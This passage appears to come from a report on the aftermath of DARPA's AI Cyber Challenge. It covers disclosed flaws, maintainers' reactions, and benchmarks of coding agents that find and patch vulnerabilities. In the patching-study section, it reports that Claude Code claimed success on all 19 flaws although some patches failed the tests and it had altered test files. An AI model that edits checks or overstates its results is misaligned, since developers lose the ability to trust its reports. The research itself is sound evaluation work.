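When the paper came out in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the ten flaws and confirmed another, but had not responded to the other six reports. In the abstract for a conference that August, Chin and colleagues give lower figures of seven flaws, one of them severe, in six projects. The abstract does not explain the change, but some of the six unanswered reports may have proved invalid. By then the team had also adapted parts of all seven finalists' systems.

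The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) gives a larger total of 25 flaws in 16 projects for Team Atlanta's work with OSS-CRS. The projects include the programming language PHP and U-Boot, which starts up many small devices.

### Prizes, data and disclosure

DARPA and its partners set aside $1.4 million for finalists. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that a team had to show it had deployed its system in critical infrastructure to receive a share. It is unclear how much of the money has been paid out.

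The organisers released the contest's materials as promised, but in stages. AIxCC's archive now contains the seven systems, the challenges, the interface and the scoring software. In early 2026, Team Atlanta was still withholding its detailed results on the flaws in the final's challenges because those challenges had not been fully released.

Team Atlanta's lab has also packaged 134 projects, some from the contest, as a benchmark called CRSBench. Users must agree not to train language models on it, and its files contain marker strings that would help reveal violations. These precautions are not very effective for the contest's own flaws, because AIxCC's public archive explains many of them in detail. A model trained after that release may recall a flaw from its training data instead of finding it independently.

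Two outside organisations, the non-profit OSTIF and the security company Ada Logics, checked the real flaws that the systems had found and reported them to maintainers. OSTIF organises security audits of open-source software. The developer news site daily.dev, summarising an OpenSSF post, gives the number of confirmed flaws as 27, compared with DARPA's 18 and Zhang and colleagues' 25. The affected projects include curl, shadowsocks-libev and the web server library Mongoose.

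### What maintainers made of the reports

Many maintainers were already tired of reports written by AI. Chin and colleagues recount that curl stopped paying for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for sending valid reports without patches. They called the reports "CVE slop" (CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities).

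A CRS can avoid both complaints by sending a proof and a patch together. But a bad patch also wastes a maintainer's time, so OpenSSF has people check reports and proposed patches before they reach a project.

The finalists' later campaigns give some idea of how many reports lead to a fix. FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* keeps a running total for that team's system, and Trail of Bits publishes one for its own drive to find and fix bugs with AI:

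| Campaign | Reported | Projects | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chin and colleagues, March 2026 | 10 flaws | 8 | 3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 flaws | 26 | 36 |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 potential bugs | 70 | 466 |

The rate for Trail of Bits is low partly because its total includes reports that reviewers closed. Projects had accepted 69% of the fixes proposed for 679 bugs, and the rest were still open. FuzzingBrain describes its 36 both as merged patches and as flaws that the projects patched, so maintainers may have written some of the fixes themselves.

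NHS England, which runs the health service in England, closed public access to some of its code repositories after receiving reports of flaws found by AI. The reports came through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. OpenSSF argued that NHS England was wrong to close the repositories, and cited guidance that publicly funded code should be open by default.

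### Specialised patchers against general coding agents

Later studies used vulnerabilities from the contest to test whether a specialized patching tool is still worth building, now that anyone can give the same job to a general coding agent.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four patcher designs on 19 Java flaws from delta scans. Each patcher received a proof, the project's tests and the change that introduced the flaw. The first design was FuzzingBrain's fixed workflow, in which ordinary software controls every step and the model only writes the patch. The second gave control to a single specialised agent, and the third to a group of specialised agents with separate roles. The fourth was Claude Code, a general-purpose agent.

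| Patcher | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| One specialised agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 of 19 |

Several of the researchers had built FuzzingBrain, so the result went against their own design. However, the sample is small, and a patch counted as correct if it stopped the proof of vulnerability and passed the tests, even if nobody had read it.

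Claude Code also claimed success on all 19. When Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed them or Claude Code had changed the test files. One of its failures was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The flawed code counts the colons in a server's address:

```java
int cnt = 1;
while (i > 0) {
    cnt++;
    i = serverAddr.indexOf(':');
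}
```

Each search starts again at the beginning of the address and finds the same colon, so the loop never ends. The group of agents using GPT-5 fixed it by starting each search just after the last colon:

```java
while ((i = serverAddr.indexOf(':', i + 1)) != -1)
    cnt++;
```

According to Xu and colleagues, Claude Code had stopped too early, without checking its first attempt against every proof.

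Claude Code's flexibility required more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It used about 100,000 to 370,000 for each flaw it fixed, while the fixed workflow with GPT-5 used 3,000 to 30,000. But specialisation did not always reduce token use. The single specialised agent used more than two million tokens on each of two flaws when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A larger test, with people reading the patches

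Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers all 63 known flaws from the final. The team tried ten combinations of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models. It gave each agent the code, a crashing input and the crash report, with no special instructions, and allowed three attempts per flaw. Team members then read all 630 patches.

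| Setup | Flaws correctly patched | Correct share of patches that passed the automatic checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 of 63 | 62% |
| Weakest setup, early 2026 | About 36 of 63 | About 60% |
| Best setups, early 2026 | About 45 of 63 | About 80% |

The 2025 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who counted a flaw as patched if any of three runs succeeded. The 2026 setups had only one run each, so the table may understate the improvement.

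The best general agents correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%, slightly more than the 43 that all seven contest systems patched together. The contest systems had a harder job because they also had to find the flaws, so it is fairer to judge their patching on the flaws they had already proved. Atlantis correctly patched 31 of the 43 flaws it proved, or 72%. By early 2026, an agent with its default settings was therefore about as good at patching as the patching component of the winning system, on a set that included flaws Atlantis never found.

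The model mattered more than the agent. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved the results, whereas agents using the same model usually differed by only a few patches. Each combination was run once, so some of those small differences are probably due to chance.

The team found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behavior, such as by exiting early and skipping later work. Other patches hid the crash without removing its cause, or added a check that was too weak. To fix a variant of Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted which protocols the library could use to look up data on other computers. The correct fix was to turn those lookups off.

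Team Atlanta found that running several agents helped. It collected the patches that passed the checks and had another agent choose the one most likely to be correct. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those of the best agent in the group. Three candidates were enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the results.

Researchers still build more elaborate systems. *Prism* (2026) describes one with several teams of agents that fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws, beating every system it was compared with by at least 27 percentage points. It also fixed 13 of the 21 flaws that had to be repaired somewhere the crash report did not mention. But the size of the lead depends on which systems are compared. In Kim and colleagues' earlier test, also on 92 of the contest's flaws, the two best Atlantis agents each produced passing patches for 84 when given five attempts.

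### Finding flaws without the contest machinery

Patching starts from a known crash, and a general agent might still be poor at finding crashes. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* describes the broadest test of this ability so far, which compared Claude Code with each project's own fuzzer on 304 planted or previously known flaws. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6 with basic instructions for finding bugs. The fuzzer and the agent each had three trials of up to eight hours, and the agent could spend up to $30 per trial.

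| Result | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Both found it | 74 |
| Only the agent found it | 170 |
| Only the fuzzer found it | 6 |
| Neither found it | 54 |

Running the fuzzer and the agent together recovered 12 of the 54 flaws that both had missed. The fuzzer still helps, but much less than in 2025, when some finalists relied on fuzzing for all their proofs. The benchmark may exaggerate the agent's lead, because some of the flaws were public before the test and the model could already have had information about them. Zhang and colleagues also got better results from fuzzers by running several kinds together.

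OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* also covers the full task of finding a flaw and then fixing it, on 51 flaws from the AIxCC final:

| Agent and model | Found | Found and fixed | Average model cost per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | $9.52 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | $1.15 |
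| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | $0.91 |

The best agent fixed 42 of these flaws (82%), while the seven contest systems together had patched 68% of the full 63. The agent had advantages, including three trials per flaw and a newer model. The test also left out 12 of the 63 flaws, which favors the agent if those were hard to fix. No one read all the patches, although the benchmark included extra proofs to test each one. If a fifth of the agent's 42 patches were wrong, as in Team Atlanta's best case, 34 would remain, still more than Atlantis's 31.

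The difference in cost is larger. Three trials on each of 51 flaws, at $9.52 a trial, cost about $1,460, or $35 for each flaw fixed. Atlantis spent about $950 on models for each correct patch in the final. Some of that paid for searching projects with no known flaws, and neither figure includes the cost of computers, but these factors can't easily explain such a wide gap. On this evidence, a finalist's elaborate system no longer has a clear advantage over a good general agent in finding and fixing flaws of this kind.

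Teams can also improve their systems. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of one contest system, which uses models from late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The new version examines one function at a time, because models given several tend to overlook some. It also describes a suspected flaw by its place in the program's logic, since models often invent line numbers. It found 36 of the final's 40 C flaws. Plain fuzzers had found 30, and Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the seven contest systems together found 36 to 38. However, the team had already competed on these flaws, so its results on new software are better evidence. The paper gives two totals for new software: 29 flaws in 12 projects, all fixed, and 41 flaws in 19 projects.

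FuzzingBrain's developers also run a leaderboard that compares models within the original system. According to Sheng and colleagues, a single model must write both the proofs and the patches for 36 challenges from the contest's rehearsals, 16 in C and 20 in Java. Each run lasts an hour, and every proof and patch earns the contest's full points. The developers reported large gaps between models and found that some were good at proofs but poor at patches. The test supplies the harness that reaches the flaw, so a high score does not show that a model could search a whole project.

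Newer models have made finding and patching security bugs very cheap. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a separate test of this work, Wonder led in November 2026 with 80.4%, at $3.66 per task. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05 per task.

### Ordinary software and real attacks

Nearly all these results concern projects that someone has already prepared for fuzzing. OSS-CRS needs at least one harness and a standard build script. Projects in OSS-Fuzz have these, but for most other software, a person or another tool must write them first.

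The systems also look mainly for errors that a sanitizer can detect. This leaves out errors that make a program give a wrong answer without crashing. For example, several reports from Trail of Bits' campaign concern go-jose, a library that checks digital signatures and that accepted some forged ones.

Security researchers also often work differently, learning of one kind of mistake and then looking for it in many projects. In OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), a member compares OSS-CRS with an agent that does this. OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to the next, resume an interrupted search or choose its own targets. These gaps probably stem from the contest, where the organisers chose and prepared every target and set each challenge as a separate task.

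None of this work tests whether a model can exploit the flaws it finds. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit flaws on its own in controlled conditions, according to OpenSSF.

A simulated company network is a harder test than either DARPA contest. An attacker must get into one computer, find passwords or further weaknesses there and use them to reach the next one, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. The 2016 machines attacked separate programs through DARPA's interface, where one break-in did not help with another, and the 2025 systems did not have to break into anything.
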